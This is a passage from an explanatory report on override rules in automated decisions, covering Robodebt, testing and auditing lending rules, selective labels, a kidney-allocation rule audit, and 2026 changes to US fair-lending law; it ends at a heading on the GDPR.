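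People who replied could still end up with a wrong debt. The website showed them the yearly income their employer had reported and asked them to confirm it. Those who confirmed it because it was correct weren't warned that the system would then spread it over fortnights in which they hadn't worked. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process, had debts based on averaging.

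Staff could do little to help. Before Robodebt, the department had used the same comparison with tax records to select about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Robodebt moved this work to the recipients. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told its officers to send people back to the website. The Royal Commission called the automated system "extremely rigid" because it would go on applying the same rules until someone changed them, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

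People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department then corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Since the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, other recipients were unlikely to hear about them.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaging couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

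Automation was only partly to blame. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet, and the Commission's overview describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The rule's main flaw had been foreseen. People with the power to stop the scheme knew about it, but the officers who dealt with recipients didn't have that power.

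A similar dispute is under way in Australian aged care. Assessors enter information about an older person into a digital tool and can't change the result, even if they think it is clinically inappropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the government was running the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to introduce reviews in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. A Senate committee wants the law to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

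### Comparing the mistakes

A mistake in a fixed rule applies to everyone the rule covers, while staff deciding case by case make different mistakes for different applicants. Which is worse depends on how many cases are unusual and how often staff misuse their discretion.

Suppose a bank gets 100,000 applications a year. Its cutoff refuses 400 people on documented parental leave, 300 of them wrongly. It also wrongly refuses 100 people for reasons nobody at the bank has thought of, such as a severance payment. Staff correct half of the wrong refusals they are allowed to change, but they also change 1% of the other decisions open to them, for bad reasons.

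| Policy | Wrong refusals corrected, parental leave | Wrong refusals corrected, unforeseen reasons | Other decisions changed for bad reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Staff may override any decision | 150 of 300 | 50 of 100 | About 1,000 |
| A rule refers refused applicants on leave to staff | 150 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 1 |

With these numbers, letting staff override any decision does more harm than good, because it corrects 200 mistakes and adds about 1,000. The referral rule does much better because it gives staff power only where they are likely to be useful, but it doesn't help people with unforeseen reasons.

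The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the answer. If staff changed only one decision in 1,000 for a bad reason, they would correct 200 mistakes and add about 100. A bank can't use the Commission's experiment or the German interviews to work out which figure is more realistic, because people in the experiment had no special knowledge to use, and the interviews didn't include a count of good and bad exceptions.

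Fixed rules also make errors easier to correct in bulk, as even Robodebt shows. Because the scheme had repeatedly made the same kind of error, the government could eventually identify the affected debts and refund or cancel them together. This would be very hard to do for thousands of unrecorded personal judgements. But the government took three years from the launch of the online system to act, although the problems were in the news within months. Being open to inspection makes a rule safer only if someone inspects it and has the authority to change it.

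A bank can't easily get both consistency and flexibility by having a language model apply its policy, because the models researchers have compared with people on such cases were usually stricter.

### Rules that may refer but never refuse

A promising compromise is to let override rules refer applications to a person but not reject them. *AllotNet*, the humanitarian aid system, follows this principle. If such a rule is wrong, it delays the application instead of rejecting it, and the reviewer has a chance to notice the mistake.

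The department's practice before Robodebt was close to this. A mismatch in the records led to a review, and an officer had to find evidence before recording a debt. This approach is expensive. Robodebt's designers wanted to follow up 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. The department would have had to hire many more officers or, as before, concentrate on the largest discrepancies. Concentrating on the largest would have missed some real overpayments, but it would also have limited how many people the department could wrongly accuse.

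A referral also has to stay open until a person decides. Robodebt gave people a chance to explain, but if they didn't reply, the system decided against them. A bank could make the same mistake if it referred applicants on leave, asked them for another document, and automatically refused those who didn't send it within a week. The rule would then often refuse applicants without anyone reviewing their case.

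Some refusals should probably remain automatic. If the law forbids lending to anyone on a sanctions list, a reviewer has nothing to decide once the bank has confirmed the person's identity. Earnest's green-card rule was different because non-citizens without a green card may be able to repay. If Earnest had referred these applicants to a reviewer, the reviewer could at least have considered their finances, but might still have treated them unfairly.

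To limit that risk, a bank could let reviewers approve applicants the model refused, but not refuse applicants it approved. This would rule out refusals based on a gut feeling, but it wouldn't prevent favouritism. Suppose the model refuses 100 people in group A and 100 in group B who are equally likely to repay, and reviewers approve 60 from A and 40 from B. Nobody is worse off than under the model alone, but the reviewers have created a gap of 20 loans between the groups. The better terms for applicants with jobs at top law firms were a favour of this kind.

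Written reasons make such gaps easier to find. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed with it and why. The employer's letter and the dates of the leave would be a good reason for approval, but "seems trustworthy" would not. Gaudeul and colleagues want banks and employers to monitor AI-assisted decisions for bias and to tell staff clearly when they should override a recommendation.

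A rule can't refer applicants whose circumstances nobody foresaw, but they can ask for a review themselves if they know why the bank refused them. In the example above, if half of the 100 people with unforeseen reasons asked and staff corrected half of those refusals, 25 would get loans. The other 75 would still be refused. People who are confident and well informed are more likely to ask.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems to managers. At a bank, such reports could lead to a rule that refers applicants with severance payments to a human reviewer, even if they don't know to ask for a review.

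## How are override rules tested and audited?

Suppose a bank adds a knockout rule to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. The bank can check the rule for faults before releasing it and record each decision so that auditors can later identify the applicants it refused under the rule. It is much harder to find out whether those refusals were right, because people who don't get a loan never have the chance to repay it.

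### Contradictions, gaps and rules that never fire

The first check is an automated search for contradictions between rules. For example, the applicant on parental leave has debt payments equal to 46% of their reduced income, so the debt limit requires the bank to refuse them, but the parental-leave rule requires it to refer them. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority. Suppose the bank puts the debt limit first.

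Calvanese and colleagues' program checks decision tables for both overlapping rules and gaps, one column at a time. It goes through the values in the first column, such as the debt ratio, and lists the rules that apply at each point. It then compares only those rules in the next column, and so on. Rules that still share some values in the last column overlap, and values that no rule covers are gaps.

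Some rules can never fire, either because a higher-priority rule already covers every case they would apply to or because their condition is impossible, such as a credit score above 900 on a scale that ends at 850. A program can detect both faults from the rules alone, but someone also has to test the rules on real applications to find any that depend on data the bank never collects.

A redundant rule fires but doesn't change any decisions, because other rules already cover the same cases. Suppose a bank has a rule that refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 50%, then adds one that refuses anyone above 40%. The old rule is now redundant, but nobody notices. If the bank later raises the new limit to 55%, the old rule will still refuse people at 52%.

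*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving contradictions between rules before checking whether a rule set is too weak or too strict. Those checks leave out situations in which rules conflict, so they can miss problems there if run first.

People also have to understand the program's reports. *LEGOS-SLEEC* describes a small test with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. For one system that assists elderly people, the old version of the program listed 15 measurements to explain a conflict, and the participants used only three of them. All four worked faster with a new version that left out irrelevant measurements, although its new auto-complete function probably helped too.

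### Testing on either side of each limit

The bank then tries invented applications just below, exactly at and just above the limit, with the expected results taken from the written policy:

| Monthly debt payments | Monthly income | Debt ratio | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,599 | $4,000 | 39.975% | Rule doesn't fire |
| $1,600 | $4,000 | 40% | Rule doesn't fire |
| $1,601 | $4,000 | 40.025% | Refuse |
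| $1,600 | $0 | Undefined | The policy doesn't say |

If the program rounds the ratio to one decimal place before comparing it with the limit, it will treat 40.025% as 40.0% and let the third applicant through. The last row covers a case that the policy's writers missed. Someone living on a severance payment may have no monthly income, and the program can't divide by zero. Depending on how the programmer handled this, it might refuse the applicant, skip the rule or stop with an error.

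### Replaying past applications

In a replay, the bank runs old applications through the system twice, with and without the new rule, and lists every decision that differs. The bank should use the information it had at the time, including any errors it has since corrected, because the records it applies the rule to in future will contain similar errors.

Suppose the bank applies the debt limit to 2,000 applications from a few years ago, and 80 approvals become refusals. Those 80 people got loans, so the bank knows that 68 repaid and 12 defaulted. At $300 earned per repaid loan and $1,000 lost per default, the rule would have avoided $12,000 in losses but given up $20,400 in profit.

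The bank may still want the rule, for example to protect people from debts they would struggle to repay. Also, 80 loans are too few to be sure that the rule loses money. Their default rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 24%, and the rule would make money if the true rate were above 23%.

A replay may be the best evidence the bank ever gets about a refusal rule. Once the rule is in force, nobody above the limit gets a loan, so the bank stops learning how such people repay. For a rule that approves people the model would refuse, a replay can identify those people, but it can't show whether they would have repaid, because the bank turned them down. Evidence about repayment comes only after the rule takes effect. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come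 from decisions made under the old one.

A replay also can't show how applicants will react to the rule. Once brokers hear about the 40% limit, some applicants will pay off a credit card before applying, and others will leave a debt off the form. The bank can observe these reactions by applying the rule to only some applicants at first. The FDIC describes a similar practice for existing credit card accounts, in which a bank tries a "challenger" strategy on some accounts and keeps its current "champion" strategy for the rest.

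### What to record

Once the rule is in use, the bank should store enough about each decision to reconstruct it. This could be the record for the applicant on parental leave:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Income $2,600, debt payments $1,200, employer's letter with dates of leave |
| Model's raw output | 26% (model version 7) |
| Cutoff | 23% |
| Provisional decision | Refuse |
| Rules that fired | Debt limit, version 1: refuse. Parental leave, version 3: refer |
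| Rule that decided | Debt limit |
| Final decision | Refuse |
| Author and approver of the debt limit | Credit policy analyst; head of credit risk |

The version numbers help when someone finds a mistake. Suppose version 2 of the parental-leave rule failed to recognise letters in a particular format. The bank can find everyone it assessed with that version and reconsider their applications. If it had recorded only the rule's name, it would have to check everyone assessed with any version of the rule.

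The record should include every rule that fired, not only the one that determined the decision. In this case, without the debt limit, the applicant would have gone to an analyst. An auditor who compared only the provisional and final decisions would miss this effect, because both are refusals. To measure a rule's effect, the auditor has to rerun the case without that rule and leave all the others in place.

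Removing one rule at a time can miss the effect of rules that overlap. If two knockout rules refuse the same 60 people whom the model would have approved, removing either rule alone changes no decisions, so each seems harmless. The auditor has to remove both to see their combined effect.

### Whom the rule refuses

With these records, the bank can calculate two rates for each rule. The firing rate is the share of applications that meet the rule's conditions. The reversal rate is the share whose outcome would be different without the rule. The bank should break both rates down by group.

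Suppose that in the first year the bank gets 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. Leaving referrals aside, the debt limit has these effects:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 100 (10%) | 180 (18%) | |
| Rule turns approval into refusal | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) | |
| Approved without the rule | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Approved with the rule | 580 (58%) | 440 (44%) | 0.76 |

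The rule lowers group B's approval rate from 83% to 76% of group A's. It doesn't mention either group, but it blocks three times as many loans to group B as to group A. If the bank had broken down its replay by group, it might have learned this before refusing anyone under the rule.

Testing the model and the debt limit separately would have missed much of the problem. The model's approval rate for group B is 0.83 times its rate for group A. The debt limit lets through 90% of group A and 82% of group B, a ratio of 0.91. A bank that accepts any ratio above 0.8 would pass both, even though the combined system's ratio is 0.76.

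The rule's effect also depends on how many of the applicants it rejects would have been refused by the model anyway. If the model already refused everyone above the debt limit, the rule would still apply to 100 people in A and 180 in B, but the approval ratio would stay at 0.83. If the model approved all of them, the rule would cut approvals to 500 in A and 320 in B, a ratio of 0.64. So the bank has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the cutoff, even if the rule stays the same.

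The ratio doesn't show why the rule affects B more, so the auditor has to read the files of the people the rule refused. Suppose 36 of the 60 people in B were on documented parental leave, compared with 4 of the 20 in A. The existing parental-leave rule couldn't help them, because it applies only when the model refuses, and the model had approved them. If the bank adds an exception to the debt limit that refers people on leave to analysts, and the analysts approve 27 of them in B and 3 in A, approvals rise to 467 in B and 583 in A, and the ratio becomes 0.80.

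The ratio also depends on chance. With only 100 applicants in each group, approval rates of 58% and 44% are compatible with a true ratio from about 0.58 to 1.00.

Most importantly, the ratio doesn't depend on whether anyone repays. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this makes approval rates easy to compare, since the bank knows whom it approved. But the ratio would be 0.76 whether 6 or 30 of the 60 people refused in B would have defaulted. If 6 would have defaulted, the bank gave up $10,200 by refusing all 60, and 54 people missed out on loans they would have repaid. If 30 would have defaulted, the bank saved $21,000 and kept those 30 people from defaulting. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, so it would distinguish these cases, but the bank can't calculate it without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

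### People who never got a loan

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome of a case, such as repayment or default, and past decisions determine which cases have labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues that used bail decisions as its main example. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them.

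A bank eventually discovers a rule's bad approvals because those applicants default, but it doesn't learn whether the applicants the rule refused would have repaid. A refusal rule can therefore be badly wrong for years without producing any evidence of the error.

Retraining the model can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Everyone in a population repays, but the model favours a trait that only one person in ten has, and the lender approves only people who have it. All the approved borrowers repay, so each time the lender retrains the model on their records, the model relies on the trait as heavily as its settings allow. If it were trained on everyone's records, the model would give the trait no weight.

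*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how misleading it can be to test a lending model on records of approved borrowers. In a simulation, a test on previously approved applicants put the default rate among people the model accepted at about 1.4%, but the rate was about 21% among those it accepted from new applicants. The error was much smaller for real microloans, typically about 3.6 percentage points, but that could still make a profitable lending policy unprofitable.

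Reject inference, which makes assumptions about how refused applicants would have repaid, helps only a little. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of correcting a model's training data, and only four did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The best reduced the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst, raising the rate to 31.4%.

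The available data may contain too little information. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. It concludes that the data can't establish the selection bias that reject inferencing tries to correct.

An override rule may use facts that the model doesn't have, such as a court judgment against the applicant. When it does, applicants with similar model inputs can differ in ways that affected whether they got a loan, and many statistical corrections fail. Kozodoi and colleagues note that some corrections remain valid if the lender knows exactly how it made its past decisions, so good records help.

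Records don't solve the second difficulty. Many corrections give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. If the bank refuses everyone above a 40% debt ratio, it has no borrowers above that limit to weight more heavily.

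### Approving a small random share

The most direct way to test an override rule is to waive it for a small random sample of applicants. Suppose a large bank's debt limit reverses 8,000 approvals a year. If the bank lets 5% of those approvals stand, it makes 400 extra loans. If 15% of these borrowers default, the bank earns $42,000 on the loans and can estimate the default rate for all 8,000 applicants to within about 3.5 percentage points. If 40% default, it loses $88,000 but learns that the rule is worth keeping.

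A small bank can't do this so easily. If its rule reverses only 80 approvals a year, waiving it for 5% of them yields four loans, and the bank could learn almost nothing from so few. It would have to waive the rule more often or wait years to collect enough loans.

The FDIC objects that lending just to improve a model is costly and potentially harmful. That objection is weaker when a bank is testing a refusal rule, because the model has already approved the applicants the rule would refuse. Some evidence also suggests that the financial cost can be small. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of decisions partly at random lowered the system's performance score by about 0.5%. Lending could easily be different, because one bad loan can cost more than one badly chosen collection call.

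The bank can reduce the risk by waiving the rule only for people slightly above the limit, such as those with ratios of up to 45%. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes controlling how far below its usual threshold a lender goes, and how often. It also suggests starting with small loans or low credit limits. These tests risk less money but are less reliable, since someone may repay a small loan and default on a larger one. The bank shouldn't waive rules that the law requires, such as a ban on lending to people on a sanctions list.

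A bank can also state a range for the hidden default rate instead of guessing it. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between people whose outcomes are known and similar people whose outcomes are hidden. Suppose 15% of the known borrowers default, and the bank assumes that the odds of default among similar people it refused are between half and double the odds among those borrowers. The default rate among the refused is then between 8% and 26%. Since the break-even rate of 23% is inside that range, the bank can't tell whether refusing them was profitable. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, but a few outcomes from refused applicants could.

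Which outcomes the bank looks for also matters. Mansouri hid the results of real loans and then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing the most informative ones removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty in his risk measure, compared with 16% when he chose at random. But these loans already existed, whereas a bank that wants to know about someone it refused would have to lend to them.

### Auditing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

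Auditors can't read every file in a large system, but they may be able to read every rule. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (October 2026), Pollack, Daillak and colleagues tried this with the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. The study used rules that a computer had learned from past decisions, not rules written by people.

The organisations that place kidneys normally offer them to hospitals in order of patient priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, often because finding a hospital to accept them took too long. The organisations can speed up placement by going out of sequence, but this passes over patients with higher priority. The researchers wanted to identify the kidneys for which going out of sequence was worthwhile.

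One kidney allocation system estimated the chance that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. If the chance was clearly above two thirds, it recommended offering the kidney in the normal sequence, and if it was clearly below, it recommended going out of sequence. When the statistics were too uncertain or two sets of rules disagreed, it made no recommendation. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it reached a recommendation for 93.5% of them using 113 rules.

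Reviewers could therefore examine 113 rules instead of 21,574 organs. For each rule, there were three options:

- keep its recommendation (62 rules);
- refer the kidneys it covers to a physician (43 rules);
- reverse its recommendation (8 rules).

After the audit, 81% of all the kidneys could still have had an automatic recommendation.

One of the eight rules covered kidneys that scored well on a general quality index but came from donors with very high creatinine, a sign that the kidneys were not working properly. Surgeons had accepted few of these kidneys quickly, so the rule sent them out of sequence. The audit proposed returning them to the normal sequence because recent studies suggest that kidneys with this kind of injury often do well after a transplant. This change would help only if surgeons became more willing to accept such kidneys, and could lead to more waste if they kept refusing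 them.

This audit was a proof of concept carried out without physicians by an AI agent based on GPT-6, an OpenAI language model. The agent chose the 20 publications to compare with the rules and set its own criteria. The researchers had told it to prioritize reconsidering rules about high creatinine, and six of the eight reversals involved such rules. They had also encouraged it to be permissive about keeping and reversing rules. The study therefore shows that a rule-by-rule audit is practical, but not that this one reached the right conclusions. Pollack and colleagues leave clinical validation to future work.

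A bank could sort its own rules in the same way. It would keep the sanctions rule and change the debt limit so that people on parental leave are referred instead of refused. The debt limit looks reasonable on paper, so the auditor would need the figures for groups A and B, as well as the rules themselves, to see whom it affects.

### Who should audit, and when to retire a rule

The person who wrote a rule is a poor choice to audit it, because they are likely to overlook the same cases again. The FDIC wants the people who check a model to be as independent as practicable, and the same makes sense for rules. An audit needs someone who can read the code and someone who knows the policy. People who deal with applicants can also help, since they hear about circumstances the rules leave out. A language model can do a first pass, as in the kidney study, if people then check its conclusions. The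 auditors also need the authority to suspend a rule, or at least quick access to someone who has it.

Every rule should have a written reason and a review date. For example, the bank may have introduced the debt limit because interest rates were rising fast and borrowers' payments might soon increase. Once rates have been stable for two years, that reason no longer applies, and someone should have to justify keeping the rule. If the bank has also stored the application that prompted a rule, as in Ripple-Down Rules, the auditor can check whether the current model still gets that case wrong.

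A low firing rate alone does not justify deleting a rule. A sanctions rule may fire once in five years and still be essential. A rule may also have stopped firing because of a fault, such as a renamed data field.

Before removing a rule, the bank should replay recent applications without it, because removal can bring a lower-priority rule back into effect, such as the forgotten 50% debt limit. The bank should also keep the retired version on file so that it can explain old decisions.

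A refusal rule can still affect the model after the bank removes the rule. If the bank trained its model on loans made under the 40% debt limit, the data include no borrowers above that limit, so the model's estimates for such applicants are largely guesswork. The bank could first lend to a limited number of them and see how they repay before relying on the model.

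## What does the law require of override rules in credit?

US anti-discrimination law applies to a lender's override rules as well as its models, but bank regulators' main guidance on models leaves out many of those rules. Under EU law, the main question is whether a person had any real say in the decision.

### Is an override rule a "model"?

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers how banks develop, test and monitor their models. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use.

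A rule is deterministic if the same application always gets the same result, which is true of nearly every override rule. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends mostly on where the rule came from:

| Rule | Basis | Excluded from the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone on the sanctions list | The law forbids the loan | Yes |
| Never lend to fund a purchase the bank considers unethical | A moral judgement | Yes |
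| Refuse above a 23% probability of default | Expected profit and default data | Probably not |
| Refuse above a 40% debt ratio | Depends on how the bank chose 40% | Unclear |

One bank might have chosen a 40% limit because its directors thought people shouldn't owe more than that. Another might have chosen the same limit after finding that defaults rise sharply above it. The code is identical, but only the first bank can easily claim the exclusion.

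The parental-leave rule is also a mixed case. It may express a view about fairness, but it also rests on the idea that a temporary drop in income predicts repayment poorly. If the bank chose the rule's conditions by studying how people on leave had repaid, the rule has a statistical basis.

A rule that doesn't qualify for the exclusion isn't automatically a model. A cutoff only compares two numbers, and it produces a decision rather than an estimate. But the 23% comes from a calculation about profit and default, and the guidance covers how banks use a model's output as well as how they produce it. A bank would find it hard to justify testing the model thoroughly without testing the cutoff at all.

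A footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls for tools outside the guidance through their own risk management and governance. The same footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover a language model that reads the lending policy and decides each application. The simplest sanctions rule is also outside the guidance.

The guidance isn't binding even where it applies. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a bank could follow all of it without asking whether a profitable rule is unfair to applicants.

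The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including its advice on limiting and counting overrides. That advice is still sensible, but SR 26-2 contains nothing as specific about overrides. More changes may follow, since the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

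### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised certain consumer rights.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A rule that denied credit to women on parental leave but not to men on parental leave would be a clear example. Choosing a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for race or sex is also disparate treatment.

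Disparate impact needs no intention. It occurs when a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised this kind of claim from 1977 until 2026 under the name "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the old test in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It came down to three questions:

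1. Does the rule have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. Does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender reasonably meet that need as well with a less unequal effect?

Suppose groups A and B in the audit example are racial groups. With the 40% debt limit, the bank approved 58% of A and 44% of B. In the replay of old loans, the limit cost the bank more in profit than it saved in losses, so the bank would have had trouble defending it as a way to make money. The bank might have argued that the limit protected borrowers. But the exception for parental leave narrowed the gap, so someone suing the bank could have argued that the limit with this exception would achieve the same aim less unequally.

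Without disparate impact claims, a person challenging an override rule would have to show that the bank meant to discriminate. That is difficult because the rule's author may never have thought about protected groups.

### The change to Regulation B

Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the change, interprets ECOA in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) as prohibiting a neutral rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Unless the debt limit met both conditions, it would be lawful under ECOA however large the gap between A and B.

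The Bureau's main argument is that ECOA's wording covers only disparate treatment. ECOA forbids discriminating "on the basis of" the characteristics it lists. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race and other characteristics. That phrase refers to the consequences of an action, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on it in 2015 when it held that the act covers disparate impact. Employment law has a similar phrase, but ECOA does not.

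It is also concerned that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims may start considering race or sex when they write policies, which ECOA is supposed to prevent. Its other practical concern is that these lenders may avoid new policies that would expand lending overall, because they can't predict the effect on each group.

The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. Critics point out that three years before Congress passed ECOA, the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Under ECOA, courts must also consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are not. The Bureau replies that a committee report can't override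 the text of a law, and that "how far" may refer to degrees of intention.

The Bureau has more difficulty with another part of the 2015 decision, in which the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. Like ECOA, that section does not mention effects. The Bureau responds that the section includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only disparate treatment were illegal, and that ECOA has no such exemption. This is a real difference, but the Court said so little about the section that it is hard to tell how much its ruling depended on the exemption.

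Judges will decide for themselves whether ECOA covers disparate impact, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two more have assumed so, but none closely analyzed the text. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, predicts that the issue will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

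### Cutoffs and credit programs for particular groups

A lower cutoff for one racial group was legally risky long before 2026. The CFPB notes that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application is typically disparate treatment. A good motive generally doesn't change this. The same problem applies to reject-option classification, which decides borderline cases by group, and to Corbett-Davies and Goel's idea of using gender to make risk estimates more accurate. A lender whose scores understate women's reliability would have to look for better neutral information instead. Age is a partial exception, since ECOA permits statistically sound scoring systems that consider it.

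ECOA also allows lenders to design special purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Until July 2026, a for-profit bank could reserve such a program for members of one racial group if they would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms under its usual standards. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the new conditions. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. If they use another protected characteristic, such as age, they need evidence for each borrower that the characteristic would have prevented that person from getting the credit without the program.

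If group B consisted of people over 60, the bank would have to produce this evidence 180 times to make the 180 extra loans that equal opportunity required. NCLC argues that such demands practically eliminate for-profit programs. The conditions don't apply to programs run by non-profits, and banks may still base programs on income or location. In June 2026 the Bureau withdrew its guidance on setting up these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

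A bank can keep a rule that refers everyone on documented parental leave, even if most of the people it helps are women, because the rule doesn't use sex. But the Bureau's wording about proxies covers an intention to advantage a group as well as to harm one. The bank has a good defence if its records show that it wrote the rule because leave reduces income only temporarily. A court might treat leave as a proxy for sex if the records show that the bank wanted an indirect way to approve more women. The written reason that auditors want for every rule could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit.

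Regulation B also forbids lenders from assuming, or inferring from aggregate statistics, that a category of people will have children and lose income as a result. A bank therefore may not write a rule that refuses newly married women because some of them will later take parental leave, though it may consider an applicant's actual income during leave.

### Mortgages, state law and the lawsuits

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court decision allowing these claims is based on the Act itself.

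For other loans, the requirements depend largely on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. On the day the Bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may still be illegal there. Massachusetts relied partly on disparate impact in the Earnest settlement. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey acted to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability, while an effort in Delaware stalled. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that month saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

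The federal change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states whose own law doesn't cover disparate impact. A lender that operates nationally can't safely stop checking its rules for unequal effects. Borrowers can still argue in court that ECOA itself covers disparate impact, whatever the regulation says.

Two lawsuits aim to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, so lenders are subject to it while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on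 October 29.

### Telling applicants which rule refused them

The Bureau left Regulation B's requirements for refusal notices unchanged. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

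Regulation B's official commentary deals directly with knockout rules, which it calls automatic denials. If one fact on file triggers a refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that fact. When a lender combines a score with another kind of assessment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed:

| What happened | What the notice has to give |
|---|---|
| The model refuses and no rule fires | The main factors in the score |
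| The model approves but the debt limit refuses | Debt payments relative to income |
| The score falls in a review band and an analyst refuses | Reasons from both the score and the analyst's review |

A bank can give the wrong reasons for a refusal if its software always takes them from the scoring model. An applicant refused because of the debt limit might then read that their credit history was too short, and spend a year fixing something that had not affected the decision.

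When the model and a rule would each have refused the applicant, the bank should probably give both reasons, because the regulation requires it to state the principal ones. An applicant who is told only about the rule's debt limit may pay off a loan, apply again and be refused again, which the bank could have predicted.

According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain in these notices how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice to the applicant on parental leave could give "income" as the reason. It wouldn't have to mention that the application would have gone to an analyst if the applicant had provided a letter from their employer with the dates of the leave.

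### Automated refusals under the GDPR

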